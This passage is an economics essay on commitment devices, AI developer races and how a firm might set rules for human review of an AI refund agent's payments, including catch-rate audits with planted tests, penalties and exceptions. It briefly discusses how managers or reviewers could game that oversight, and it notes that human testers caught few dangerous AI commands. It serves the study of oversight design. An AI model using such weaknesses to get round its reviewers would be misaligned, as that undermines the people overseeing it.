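Suppose two firms, Northgate and Southgate, each choose between strict and lax review. Northgate would earn 8 by being lax alone, while Southgate would earn only 5. If Southgate can see Northgate's choice perfectly, it makes the same choice, so Northgate chooses strict and earns 6. Now suppose the report Southgate receives is wrong 1% of the time. If Southgate were certain that Northgate would be strict, it would dismiss any report of lax review as an error and stay strict. Northgate could then go lax and earn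 8 without Southgate responding. Southgate can work this out, so it cannot be certain that Northgate will be strict. If neither firm randomises, the only equilibrium is for both to be lax.

Noise in the reports of a rival's choice does less damage when both firms have the assurance-game payoffs. Strict review by both is an equilibrium even if neither firm sees the other's choice, so it survives a little noise. But the noise also makes the bad equilibrium, in which both review laxly, possible again, because a rival who firmly expects lax review could dismiss a report of strict review as a mistake.

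Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. Bagwell's game always has one that comes close to full commitment when the noise is small. In the Northgate example, Northgate is strict 99.5% of the time, and Southgate responds to a report of lax review by going lax about 41% of the time, just often enough to remove Northgate's gain from cheating. Northgate then earns about 5.98, almost the full 6. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, calculated that such an equilibrium exists in Bagwell's own example as long as the signal is right at least 75% of the time, so the reports needn't be very accurate.

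People seem to behave much as this reply predicts. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had students play a version of Bagwell's game for money, with signals that were wrong 0%, 1% or 10% of the time. By the fifth round, 19 of the 20 leaders in the 1% group chose the move that pays only if the follower responds to it. In the 10% group, the number rose from 7 of 20 in the first round to 14. Followers mostly believed the signal. When it indicated commitment, they responded as if there were none in only 16 of 212 cases. But the students had several rounds to learn, and a firm deciding whether to bind itself for five years may get only one chance.

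A rival might also choose not to check whether a firm has bound itself. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that if observing the leader's move costs the follower even a little, fully rational players in many standard games act as if the move could not be observed. A rival who already expects strict review has no reason to pay for the audit report. The result weakens when players are not perfectly rational, and *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment when followers can pay for a more precise signal. A firm that wants rivals to follow its example would still be wise to publish its audit results for free.

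### Races between AI developers

The most direct work on safety and competition concerns companies that develop AI, which often have more to gain from being first than a retailer does. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities as the joint most severe of 24 AI risks. They estimated a 16.6% chance that competition will cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds new safeguards.

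*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with one winner. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams.

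If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. But if the two fully hostile teams learn each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because teams that know the race is close choose lower safety levels.

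That result seems to count against openness, but the teams choose their safety levels only once and cannot respond to their rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who can respond to each other. Each continually chooses how fast to advance, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. If the leading developer gets ahead of safety research, both developers risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

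The outcome depends on how the effective hazard, a measure of that risk, compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is the rate at which a developer's own progress raises its profit and β is the rate at which a rival's progress lowers it. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is below 0.5, both developers earn more by racing than by keeping pace with safety research, and no joint slowdown lasts. Between 0.5 and 1, both would prefer to slow down together, but racing is also an equilibrium, much as in the assurance game. Above 1, a developer gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races, so permanent racing by both is not an equilibrium.

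In one example in the middle range, a leader that slows down when its rival never will earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing at once. The model includes only the companies' own lost profits, so developers may race at levels of risk that the public would reject.

When developers can hide their progress until they release a product, a slowdown in the middle range may survive only if rivals find out soon enough, because a developer that cheats in secret builds a lead its rival can't undo. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by placing outside evaluators inside the companies. The two models support letting rivals see each other's conduct while they can still respond, and give less reason to publicise how close the race is. For a refund firm, that would mean publishing its catch rate but perhaps not its plans for a faster agent.

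Pledges can help in this kind of race if breaking them is penalized. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simulates 100 competitors who copy whatever succeeds. Skipping precautions makes a competitor 1.5 times as fast, but may lead to a disaster that wipes out its winnings. When the probability of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off taking precautions, but the practice of skipping them still spreads.

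The researchers then let pairs of competitors in their model pledge to be safe. A pledge took effect only if both made it. Those who pledged skipped precautions if their partner refused, and anyone who broke a pledge could be slowed down as a penalty. This was in effect "strict if you are" with a penalty for cheating. It produced more safety in the dilemma range than punishing unsafe behaviour alone, and it left competitors free to take risks where the gains justified them. However, the researchers assumed that partners notice a broken pledge.

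An experiment with people gave less clear-cut results. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race of at least five rounds. Unsafe development moved a player 1.5 steps a round instead of 1, but it also raised the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which had language models play the same race, reports that a safe player earned 1 per round against a safe opponent and 0.6 against an unsafe one. An unsafe player earned 2.4 against a safe opponent and 2.0 against an unsafe one.

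The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The opponent's last move was a better predictor. In an unplanned analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if that move had been unsafe. Players also seemed to take more risks when they fell behind, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The players were individuals in a short game, with no board, compliance department or customers to answer to. If managers react in a similar way, a single visible lapse by one firm could loosen review at its rivals more than a change in the danger itself would.

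## What the rule should measure, how tight it should be and when to allow exceptions

A firm that decides to bind itself must still choose what to promise. The refund firm could promise to review a certain share of refunds, to stop a minimum share of the bad ones, to follow a named procedure, or to change any of these only slowly. A manager under pressure can technically keep each of these promises while protection against bad refunds falls.

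### Four possible promises

A promise to review a set share of actions is the easiest to check, since anyone with access to the log can count the reviews. But if the firm promises only that a person will review 10% of refunds, the manager can send the reviewers the 100 smallest. Promising to review every refund above $200 prevents that, but a $390 refund goes unreviewed if the agent pays it in two parts of $195. Under either rule, the manager can double each reviewer's caseload, which cuts the cost of a review from $10 to $5 without changing the share reviewed.

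A minimum catch rate is closer to what the firm wants, but it can mislead if it covers only the refunds that reach a reviewer. Suppose 35 bad refunds a week exceed $200 and reviewers stop 28 of them, a catch rate of 80%. The manager then raises the threshold to $2,000. Only one bad refund a week now reaches the reviewers, who have more time to examine it. The reported catch rate rises to 95%, but the firm pays 27 more bad refunds a week. The promised rate has to cover every bad refund above the original $200, including those nobody reviews.

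The firm could instead promise to follow a procedure, such as having a trained employee compare each large refund with the order and the customer's past claims. An auditor can confirm that the employee opened both records, but not that the employee read them. The procedure can also become outdated. If fraudsters start submitting edited photographs of damaged goods, comparing these records won't detect the edits, and the promise may stop the firm from adopting a check that would.

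Requiring the firm to make changes slowly leaves it the most freedom to act on what it learns. The firm might promise 90 days' notice before it alters the threshold, the caseload or the tests. But protection can fall without any such change, as it will if refunds triple and the number of reviewers stays the same. A manager could also give notice every quarter, whether or not a change is planned, to be able to loosen the rule without waiting.

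Of the four, only the catch rate would reveal that reviewers had stopped paying attention. It is also the hardest to verify.

### Measuring a catch rate

Suppose an outside auditor plants 59 tests in the queue and the reviewers catch them all. If their true catch rate were 95%, the chance of 59 catches in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.049, and at any lower rate it would be smaller. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate exceeds 95%. At that confidence level, n catches in a row show that the rate exceeds r if rⁿ is below 0.05, so 14 are enough for 80% and 299 for 99%. A single miss raises the number of tests needed to show a catch rate above 95% from 59 to 93.

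A perfect score is good evidence, but requiring one is harsh, because reviewers who catch 99% of bad refunds would get through 59 tests without a miss only 55% of the time. Using more tests and allowing some misses is fairer. If reviewers catch at least 87 of 100, the auditor can be 95% confident that their true rate is above 80%, and reviewers with a true rate of 90% will pass about 88% of the time. A hundred tests a quarter is roughly one a day and costs the firm $1,000 in reviewers' time. It is unclear whether people alone can reach 80%, since Anthropic's testers stopped fewer than 14% of dangerous commands.

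These calculations assume that the tests are independent and typical of real bad refunds, but the tests may be neither. The people who write them tend to use frauds they already know. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of duplicate claims but only 20% of claims made with a dishonest supplier's help. If every test is a duplicate claim, the measured catch rate is 95%. But if real bad refunds are half duplicate claims and half claims involving a supplier, the true rate is 57.5%.

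Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests, perhaps because the invented customers have no purchase history, and be careful only with them. Fifty-nine versions of one trick, all given to one alert reviewer on a Monday morning, are poor evidence of how well a tired colleague would catch other frauds on a Friday night. A planted test must also do no harm if a reviewer approves it, so the auditor will probably avoid the largest payments, where a real miss would cost most. An auditor can reduce these problems by copying frauds that the firm discovered too late, spreading the tests across reviewers and hours, and comparing the measured rate with losses discovered later.

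### How large the penalty must be

To deter a lapse, the chance of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating.

If the manager doubles each reviewer's caseload, the firm saves $5 on each of the quarter's 9,000 reviews, or $45,000, but the catch rate falls from 90% to 75%. The firm owes a penalty if its reviewers catch fewer than 80 of the auditor's 100 tests. At a 75% catch rate, this happens about 85% of the time, so the penalty must exceed $45,000 ÷ 0.85, or about $53,000, to outweigh the savings. If the manager has a β of 0.7 and the penalty arrives the following quarter, it must exceed about $76,000.

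With only ten tests and a pass mark of eight, overloaded reviewers would fail 47% of the time, and reviewers who catch 90% would fail 7% of the time through bad luck. Cheating therefore adds only 40 percentage points to the manager's risk, so the penalty has to exceed about $111,000 to deter it. About $95,000 would be enough if honest reviewers never failed. With a hundred tests, they fail less than once in a thousand quarters. The 90 additional tests cost $900 and reduce the necessary penalty by about $58,000, so a firm that can't credibly promise to pay a large penalty should pay for more tests.

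### Promising inputs or outcomes

Economists have long argued about whether to hold a central bank to a rule for interest rates, which it controls, or to an inflation target, which it can only influence. Halac and Yared (2018), in *Instrument-Based vs. Target-Based Rules*, compared the two approaches in a model that also fits the refund firm. In the firm's case, the owners set a rule for a manager who always wants to loosen review further than they would. The right amount of loosening depends on conditions, such as how much fraud there is, and the manager has a private but imperfect forecast of them. The owners can punish the manager only in ways that also hurt themselves, such as firing someone they would otherwise keep.

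Under an input rule, the owners punish the manager for loosening review beyond a set point. The best such rule in this model leaves the manager no discretion, so review stays the same even when conditions change. Under an outcome rule, the owners punish the manager if results are bad enough. The manager can then act on the forecast, but will sometimes be punished for bad luck. Halac and Yared found that outcome rules are better if the forecast is precise enough, and input rules are better otherwise. A more biased manager strengthens the case for input rules, while a harsher available penalty strengthens the case for outcome rules. The best outcome rule has enough slack that a manager who behaves as intended usually escapes punishment. A pass mark of 80 gives the same kind of slack to reviewers who should catch 90.

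A firm that has just deployed an agent is probably better suited to input rules, because its managers can't yet predict how the agent will fail. A payments team with years of fraud records could more reasonably accept an outcome rule.

The best rule in the model combines the two. The manager may loosen review up to a first limit whatever the outcome, and beyond it only if the outcome is good enough, but never past a second limit. The refund firm could allow any threshold up to $200, allow one between $200 and $500 only while the auditor's tests go well, and forbid anything higher. In an interview with Columbia Business School, Yared recommended that central banks do something similar, following input rules in normal times and switching to targets in extraordinary ones.

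### How much freedom to leave the manager

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a consumer who will be tempted to overspend but will also learn something useful before choosing. The consumer divides a fixed sum between spending now (c) and saving (k) after learning how urgent today's needs are, a number θ that nobody else can verify. The consumer values the two at θU(c) + W(k) when planning, but at θU(c) + βW(k) when choosing, with β below 1. The only available remedy is to remove some of the options in advance.

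Suppose the refund firm's fixed sum is 100 staff hours a day, which the manager divides between answering customers, which has an immediate benefit, and reviewing refunds, which has a later one. Urgency is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 on the quietest day to 1.5 on the busiest, and β is 0.7. The value of hours is logarithmic, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the last. On a day of average urgency, the owners would want 50 hours of review, but the manager would choose 41.

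The best rule is then a floor of about 46 hours, with the manager free to choose anything above it. On the quietest day, the manager chooses 58 hours. On the busiest, the manager would like 32 and the owners would accept 40, but both are held to 46 because there is no way to verify how busy the day is. The floor binds on 69% of days in this example, and it is set at the level the owners would choose for the average of those days.

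The owners gain little from leaving the manager free to do very little review. On a day with urgency θ, a manager with β = 0.7 chooses the amount of review the owners would choose at urgency θ ÷ 0.7. Once θ passes 1.05, θ ÷ 0.7 exceeds 1.5, the highest urgency that ever occurs. No real day could justify so little review, so the owners lose nothing by forbidding it. The best floor starts to bind earlier, at a θ of about 0.81. If the temptation were weaker, with β = 0.9, the best floor would drop to about 42 hours and bind on only 27% of days.

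Amador and colleagues found that the best rule always includes a floor, and that the floor is the whole rule if one condition holds. Let F(θ) be the share of days with urgency up to θ, and f(θ) the density, or how common days of that urgency are. The condition is that F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) never falls as θ rises over the range where the manager is still free to choose. With β = 0.7, this means that the density can fall by at most about 4.3% for each 1% rise in urgency. Many common distributions meet this condition, and it is easier to meet when temptation is mild.

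If busier days become rare more abruptly than that, the owners can do better by also removing some options in the middle. For example, they might offer only a normal rule and a busy-day rule, so that the many slightly busy days follow the normal rule. *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, by Ambrus and Egorov, corrected two of the original results and showed that the best arrangement can include a deliberately wasteful penalty, even in the most urgent cases. A plain floor is still a sensible starting point, but it may not be the best possible rule.

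The model also assumes that a forbidden option stays forbidden, whereas someone at the refund firm can always change the settings. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) studies a government that is tempted to overspend and can break any limit if it accepts a penalty. The penalty has a maximum size and hurts both society and the government. Under a somewhat stricter condition on how shocks are distributed, the best rule is still a single limit, with the maximum penalty for any breach. But if the maximum penalty is too small to enforce the ideal limit, the rule has to set a looser one.

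In the staff-hours example, suppose the largest available penalty is half of what would keep the manager to 46 hours on the busiest day. The owners should then lower the floor to about 42 hours, which the manager will respect every day. If very busy days were rare enough, they might do better to keep a tighter floor and let the manager breach it on those days and accept the penalty. An occasional breach therefore doesn't prove that a rule has failed. Governments comply with their fiscal limits only about half the time, according to International Monetary Fund figures that Halac and Yared cite. Stronger penalties allow a tighter limit and make breaches less common.

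The case for all-or-nothing penalties depends on the penalties hurting both sides. If they hurt only the government, Halac and Yared note, graded penalties could produce the ideal result. The refund firm's owners could approximate this by deducting more from the manager's bonus for each review hour missed and keeping the money.

### Exceptions that cost something

A limit that the manager may break by accepting a penalty resembles an escape clause, a term stating in advance when a commitment may be suspended. Early-1990s research on central banks showed why such a clause can work better than a rigid rule. In one well-known model, a government is tempted to raise output by allowing more inflation, so it hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. Average inflation falls, but the banker does too little to help when a shock hits the economy. The government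 therefore keeps the power to override the banker, but incurs a penalty if it does.

After a small shock, overriding the banker isn't worth the penalty, so the commitment holds. After an extreme shock, an override would be worth it, and the banker, knowing this, gives way before the government has to act. The government ends up better off than it would with a rigid banker or no commitment. But it has to choose both the penalty for an override and exactly how strict the banker will be, and few real governments could judge either so precisely.

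Suppose the refund firm's manager would gain $3,000 by suspending review in a busy week, while suspending it during a payment-system failure that leaves thousands of customers waiting would save the firm $100,000. If suspension is free, the manager will use it every busy week, but if it is impossible, the firm will lose $100,000 in the failure. A $20,000 charge for each suspension would prevent the busy-week suspensions and still allow one during the failure.

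The firm could also make the manager prove that an exception is needed. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, added an audit to the usual model of a biased but better informed decision-maker. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule gives the manager freedom up to a limit and allows more only after an audit confirms the need. Auditing every decision is never worthwhile, however little audits cost. The rule also restrains managers who never request an audit, because they can no longer claim an emergency on an ordinary day.

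If audits are more expensive, the owners may do better to audit moderate requests and approve the largest without an audit. This works only if they can commit to decisions they will regret once they know the facts. If they can't, the limit with an audited exception is again the best rule whenever audits are worth using.

Trade agreements have the same structure. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes how World Trade Organization members may set tariffs freely below an agreed cap but must verify their circumstances to exceed it. Germany's fiscal rule shows how much an exception's wording can matter. Until 2010, the government could exceed its limit during a “distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium”, according to Halac and Yared. The clause now covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and parliament must approve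 both its use and a plan to pay back the excess. For the refund firm, an exception for “exceptional business conditions” would resemble the old German wording, whereas an outsider can confirm that a payment system has been down for four hours.

Even an exception that carries a penalty can backfire if people doubt that the rule will be kept. Obstfeld's *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* studies governments that fix their exchange rates but can devalue if they accept political damage. Such an escape clause can raise welfare, but it can also leave a country far worse off than an irrevocably fixed rate would. If workers expect a devaluation, for example, they may demand higher wages, which make exports less competitive and the devaluation harder to avoid. Similarly, reviewers at the refund firm who expect the manager to suspend review might look for other jobs, and the resulting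 backlog could make suspending review worth the $20,000 it costs.

### What changes when there are rivals

None of these models includes a competitor who gains when the firm holds back. In them, the owners and the manager disagree about the same choice, and the rule protects the owners' earlier judgement. But a rival's behaviour can change that judgement. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, even patient owners would want to loosen review, and a floor calculated from β will not prevent that.

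The deterrence condition also covers competition with rivals, because the gain from cheating can include the customers won. If faster refunds added $60,000 to quarterly profit, the gain in the earlier example would rise to $105,000, and the penalty needed to deter cheating would rise from about $53,000 to about $124,000. But a penalty that large would also hold the firm to its promise while a lax rival took its customers. The firm could limit its losses with an exception that applies once an outsider confirms that a named rival has stopped reviewing. Some AI developers' safety policies have a similar exception. The promise would then be a conditional commitment, so two firms with such exceptions could still both end up lax.

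Amador and colleagues also consider people who ignore how their choices benefit others, such as neighbours who enjoy the sight of a well-kept house. If the authorities can restrict choices but not tax them, a minimum standard is again part of the best policy. Reviewing a payroll agent also benefits others, because errors harm employees who had no say in how carefully the firm checked. If the same minimum applied to every payroll firm, none could win customers by going below it.

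The models also assume that whoever writes the rule knows how often each kind of day occurs. Nobody knows how often or how badly a new agent will fail, so a figure like 46 hours can only be a first estimate. This makes it more valuable for the firm to be able to revise the rule.

### A rule for the refund firm

For a review threshold, the theory supports a minimum level of review that the firm can exceed, an outside test of whether the reviews work, and exceptions that are burdensome to use. The refund firm could promise that a person will review every refund above $200, with at most 25 cases per reviewer a day so that growth doesn't reduce the attention each case gets. The numbers here are illustrative.

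| Change | When it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Stricter review | At once |
| A threshold between $200 and $500 | 90 days after public notice, if the latest tests caught at least 87 of 100 |
| A new check that stops at least as many bad refunds in outside tests | 14 days after the results |
| Emergency suspension | At once, for $20,000, and for three days at most |
| A threshold above $500 | Never during the term of the promise |

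The tests should cover all refunds above $200, and a test refund that the agent pays without review should count as a miss. The manager can then raise the review threshold only if an automated check covers the refunds that reviewers no longer see. The firm needs at least 87 catches to loosen the rule but pays a penalty only below 80. From 80 to 86, the evidence is too weak to justify either, so the rule stays the same. After an emergency suspension, the reviewers should go back through the refunds they skipped, much as Germany has to repay its excess borrowing.

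No model here gives a length for the notice period. A wait works against present bias only if it pushes the savings beyond what the manager treats as the present. That means at least a quarter for a manager with a quarterly budget, and it may mean a year for one with an annual bonus. If the reviews prove worthless, a year's wait would cost the firm $365,000, compared with $14,000 under the 14-day route for a proven replacement, so the firm needs that faster route more as the notice gets longer. To stop the manager from keeping a notice permanently in reserve, each notice should lapse if the firm doesn't use it within two weeks, and the firm should then have to wait six months before giving another.

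Requiring advance notice can also help against a rival, as long as both firms are still strict. If each must announce a weaker rule 90 days ahead and one does so, the other can give notice the next day. The first firm would then be the only lax one for a day instead of a quarter or more, which leaves it little time to profit.

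## Who takes up commitment devices, and who breaks them

The refund firm's rule helps only if somebody agrees to be bound by it and then keeps to it. Economists have tested both steps, mostly on individuals such as savers, smokers and gym members. *How are Preferences For Commitment Revealed?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) lists 31 studies that offered people commitment contracts. On average, 35% of participants accepted penalties with no financial upside, and 46% agreed to restrict their own future choices. It now looks doubtful that such figures show many people know they have a self-control problem and want help with it. Economists have usually taken them as proof of this, because someone without such a problem has little reason to accept either kind of contract. Many of those who signed also went on to break their contracts.

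### Locked savings and forfeited deposits

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), worked with a rural bank in the southern Philippines. The bank offered 710 clients an account that locked their money until they reached a date or savings target they had chosen. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so clients earned nothing extra for accepting the lock. Even so, 202 of them (28%) opened one.

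A year later, clients who had been offered the locked account, including those who refused it, had increased their savings by 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group, or about four-fifths of their average balance at the start. Some of the gain may have come from the visit in which the bank made the offer. A third group got a visit that encouraged saving but did not offer the account, and the difference in average savings between the two visited groups was small enough to be chance. But clients offered the account were clearly more likely than the third group to have increased their savings at all.

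Half of the locked accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, and only 6 of the 62 clients who had set a target amount had reached it. The contract stopped people from withdrawing money but didn't require them to add more. Similarly, a refund firm's promise never to cut its reviewers' budget would not make anyone read the cases.

The same bank later offered smokers a harsher contract, described in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010). A smoker paid money into an account for six months, without interest, and then took a urine test for nicotine. Anyone who failed lost the whole balance to charity. Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11%) signed. Convenience made a large difference, with about 12% signing when a collector picked up the deposit each week and about 4% when they had to take it to the bank themselves.

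Two-thirds of the smokers who signed failed the test and lost their money, but the offer of a commitment device still helped smokers as a group. At a surprise test after a year, with no deposits at stake, smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, where roughly 9% to 15% passed.

Smokers who passed at six months had staked 1,080 pesos on average, and those who failed had staked 277. The larger deposits may have kept people from smoking, or the most determined smokers may have deposited more. Because the smokers chose the amounts, the experiment can't separate these explanations. Karlan was president of stickK.com, a website that offers commitment contracts, and Zinman advised it.

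### Workers and drivers who gave up pay

A year-long experiment at a data-entry office in Mysore, India, is closer to the setting of a firm. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, paid 102 workers 0.03 rupees for each field they typed accurately. On some days, workers could set themselves a target. Meeting it earned them only the usual rate, but missing it halved the rate for the whole day. A worker who typed 5,300 fields would normally earn 159 rupees, but only 79.50 after missing a target of 5,500.

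Workers chose a target above zero 36% of the time. Those who accepted the penalty contract produced about 6% more, roughly the effect of an 18% rise in the piece rate. Kaur and colleagues also checked whether the workers who chose the contract were the workers who needed it. Output was 8% higher on the weekly payday than at the start of the pay week, which suggests that workers tried harder when the reward was close. Workers who showed this pattern more strongly than average were 49% more likely to set a target.

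As workers gained experience, their choices better matched their needs. Many tried the penalty contract early on, and after two months those with a strong payday pattern were 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than those with a weak one. But these workers could see their output on screen within about 15 minutes and collected their pay every week. A firm whose agent causes one serious loss in five years would learn about its weakness much more slowly.

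The workers were about as likely to set a target the evening before as on the morning of the work, which didn't fit the theory. A present-biased worker should want a stricter target when choosing the evening before. Kaur and colleagues suggest that a target was less risky in the morning because workers then knew how their commute had gone and whether the network was slow. They came up with this explanation after seeing the data.

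Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, found that some people would give up a substantial amount of money to bind themselves. He recruited 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai who drank heavily and asked them to visit an office every evening for three weeks. Under the sobriety contract, a driver received 60 rupees for arriving after drinking and 120 for arriving sober. Some drivers could choose between this contract and a fixed payment. About half preferred the contract to a fixed 120 rupees, even though it could never pay more than that. About a third preferred it to a fixed 150, giving up at least 30 rupees a day, or about a tenth of their income, to have a reason to stay sober.

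The contract raised the share of drivers who arrived sober by 13 percentage points, but it barely changed how much they drank, since they mostly moved their drinking to later in the evening. They also saved over 50% more at the office, so daytime sobriety had some value even without a fall in total drinking. A manager could similarly shift reviewers' effort towards the hours of an audit, which is another reason to spread planted tests across the week.

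### Why people seldom pay to be bound

The rickshaw drivers were unusual. In a study of work tasks that Schilbach cites, more than half of the participants accepted a restriction on their future choices when it was free, but only 9% did when it cost 25 cents. Commitment is rarer still outside experiments. In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, Laibson (2015) observes that very few commitment devices have reached the market without the help of behavioural economists or their students. This is puzzling because the theory of present bias seemed to predict strong demand for them.

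Laibson argues that being bound usually isn't worth it, even to people who need it. In his model, someone has a one-hour job to do, such as enrolling in a pension plan. The job costs $20 of effort on average, but the cost varies from day to day, and the person learns each day's cost only that morning. In his main example, the cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40. Each day of delay costs another $5. The person has a β of 0.7 and can sign a contract the day before to do the job on the first day, whatever it costs.

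A perfectly patient person would wait for a day when the job cost $20 or less, and would pay $15 on average, including the cost of delay. The present-biased person holds out for less than about $14.70 and ends up paying about $15.97, so procrastination wastes only 97 cents. Under the contract, the job would cost $20 on average, because the person has to do it even on a day when the cost is high, so someone who understood all this would refuse the contract even if signing it were free.

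The contract becomes worthwhile when the future is easier to predict. With the other numbers unchanged, it is worth having if the cost of the job always falls between $7.50 and $32.50, or within any narrower range around $20. Even then, a modest price can put people off. If the job always costs $20, someone who knows their own β will never let procrastination push the total above $20 ÷ 0.7, or about $28.57, because at that point they would rather do the job today. A contract can therefore save them at most about $8.57, and Laibson thinks arranging one might cost about $5 in money and trouble.

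People who underestimate their own present bias, whom economists call partially naive, see even less reason to sign. (A fully naive person expects to have no present bias in future and sees no use for a contract.) Suppose someone with a β of 0.7 believes it will be 0.85. They think procrastination can cost them at most 20 ÷ 0.85 − 20, or $3.53, so they will turn down a contract that costs $5 to set up, even when it would have saved them more than that.

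These results depend on the numbers, and Laibson does not argue that commitment is always a bad choice. In his example, a procrastinator without the contract delays the task only briefly. A manager who skips a refund review can't wait for an easier day to do it, because the money will have gone, so commitment is more valuable to the refund firm than to the procrastinator. But like the procrastinator, the firm cannot predict which days will be terrible.

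### Contracts to exercise more, and to exercise less

If people have so little reason to sign, it is odd that a third to a half do in experiments. Carrera and colleagues suspected that some participants were making mistakes or trying to please the researchers. They tested this by making 1,292 gym members an offer that no standard theory of self-control would give them a reason to accept.

Each member chose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they visited the gym a certain number of times in the next month. The conditional payment could never be larger, so choosing it looks like a wish to be bound. About 64% chose it for at least 8 visits, 49% for at least 12 and 32% for at least 16. The researchers also offered a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only for making fewer than 8, 12 or 16 visits, and between 28% and 34% of members chose the conditional payment.

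The members who signed up to exercise more were also the most likely to sign up to exercise less, though a few people may want help to stay away from the gym. People who expected to go far more often than the limit were almost as likely to take a "fewer visits" contract as people who expected to stay below it. In effect, somebody who planned 15 visits was betting $80 on making fewer than 8. Carrera and colleagues tested and rejected the explanations that members had confused the two offers or stopped paying attention.

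They think many people have only a vague sense of what a commitment contract is worth. Suppose a hundred people would all be slightly better off refusing, but twenty misjudge the contract's value and sign. Errors in the other direction can't offset those signatures, because nobody can sign fewer than zero contracts. A researcher who counts the signatures will conclude that a fifth of the group wants to be bound.

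Signing a commitment contract is also cheapest for the people who need it least. A member who is certain to visit the gym 12 times risks nothing by promising to, while one with a 30% chance of falling short gives up $24 on average. Carrera and colleagues cite studies, including an earlier gym study by Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, in which people with the fewest signs of a self-control problem were sometimes the most likely to sign. They also note that workers in the Mysore experiment would have met over 90% of their targets anyway.

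Some members were told about their own past attendance and how far earlier participants had overestimated theirs. Their forecasts became more realistic, and the share taking contracts to exercise more fell by an average of 7 percentage points. If taking a contract were a sign of self-awareness, one would expect that share to rise.

The gym members did want to change their behaviour, though. When the researchers asked how much they would pay to be rewarded for each visit, they valued an extra dollar per visit at $0.55 to $1.40 more than they expected to earn from it. That implies they would pay between $0.83 and $2.10 to get themselves to the gym one more time. So their wish for help could be measured, but signing a penalty contract was a poor sign of it. The contracts also changed what people did, so a change in behaviour doesn't prove that the right people signed.

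### Savers who chose penalties too weak to hold them

People who do need a commitment contract may choose a bad one. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2015) studied 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines and offered half of them a savings account that required a fixed deposit every week or fortnight. When they signed, savers chose the penalty they would owe to charity if they fell behind, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos.

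About 27% of people who received the offer accepted it, and 55% of those defaulted, paying between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. The offer still raised average savings at the bank by 585 pesos, compared with 148 for an account that only restricted withdrawals, so a bank that looked only at the averages would have considered it a success.

Nearly all of John's clients either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the plan. Bad luck could explain some of the defaults, but it would have stopped savers at different times. Eighty per cent of the clients had chosen the smallest penalty allowed, and John thinks that for many of them it was too small to overcome the temptation to skip a deposit. She also found some support for overoptimism about income and conflict within the household as explanations.

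A weak penalty appeals most to people who know they will be tempted but underestimate how strongly. For the refund manager with a β of 0.7, skipping a day's 100 reviews is worth $160. If the manager expects a β of 0.8, the predicted value of skipping is only 100 × ($10 − 0.8 × $12), or $40. A penalty of $50 a day looks sufficient, so the manager signs, skips the reviews anyway and pays $50 every day. A manager who knew their β was 0.7 would see that $50 was too little, and would either insist on a penalty above $160 or refuse to sign. A fully naive manager would expect no temptation and see no need for a penalty.

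John's data fit this pattern. Present-biased savers who seemed well aware of their bias were less likely to open the account, and less likely to default if they opened one. The smokers' deposits are also consistent with the pattern, since those who failed had staked about a quarter as much as those who passed.

*Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) describes an experiment by Fedyk in which participants had an average β of 0.82, where 1 means no present bias and lower values mean more. They estimated other people's β at 0.87, which was nearly right, but their own at 1.03. A director or an auditor might therefore predict a manager's lapses better than the manager would. These results suggest that the person facing the temptation should not set the penalty.

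### Farmers, committees and employers

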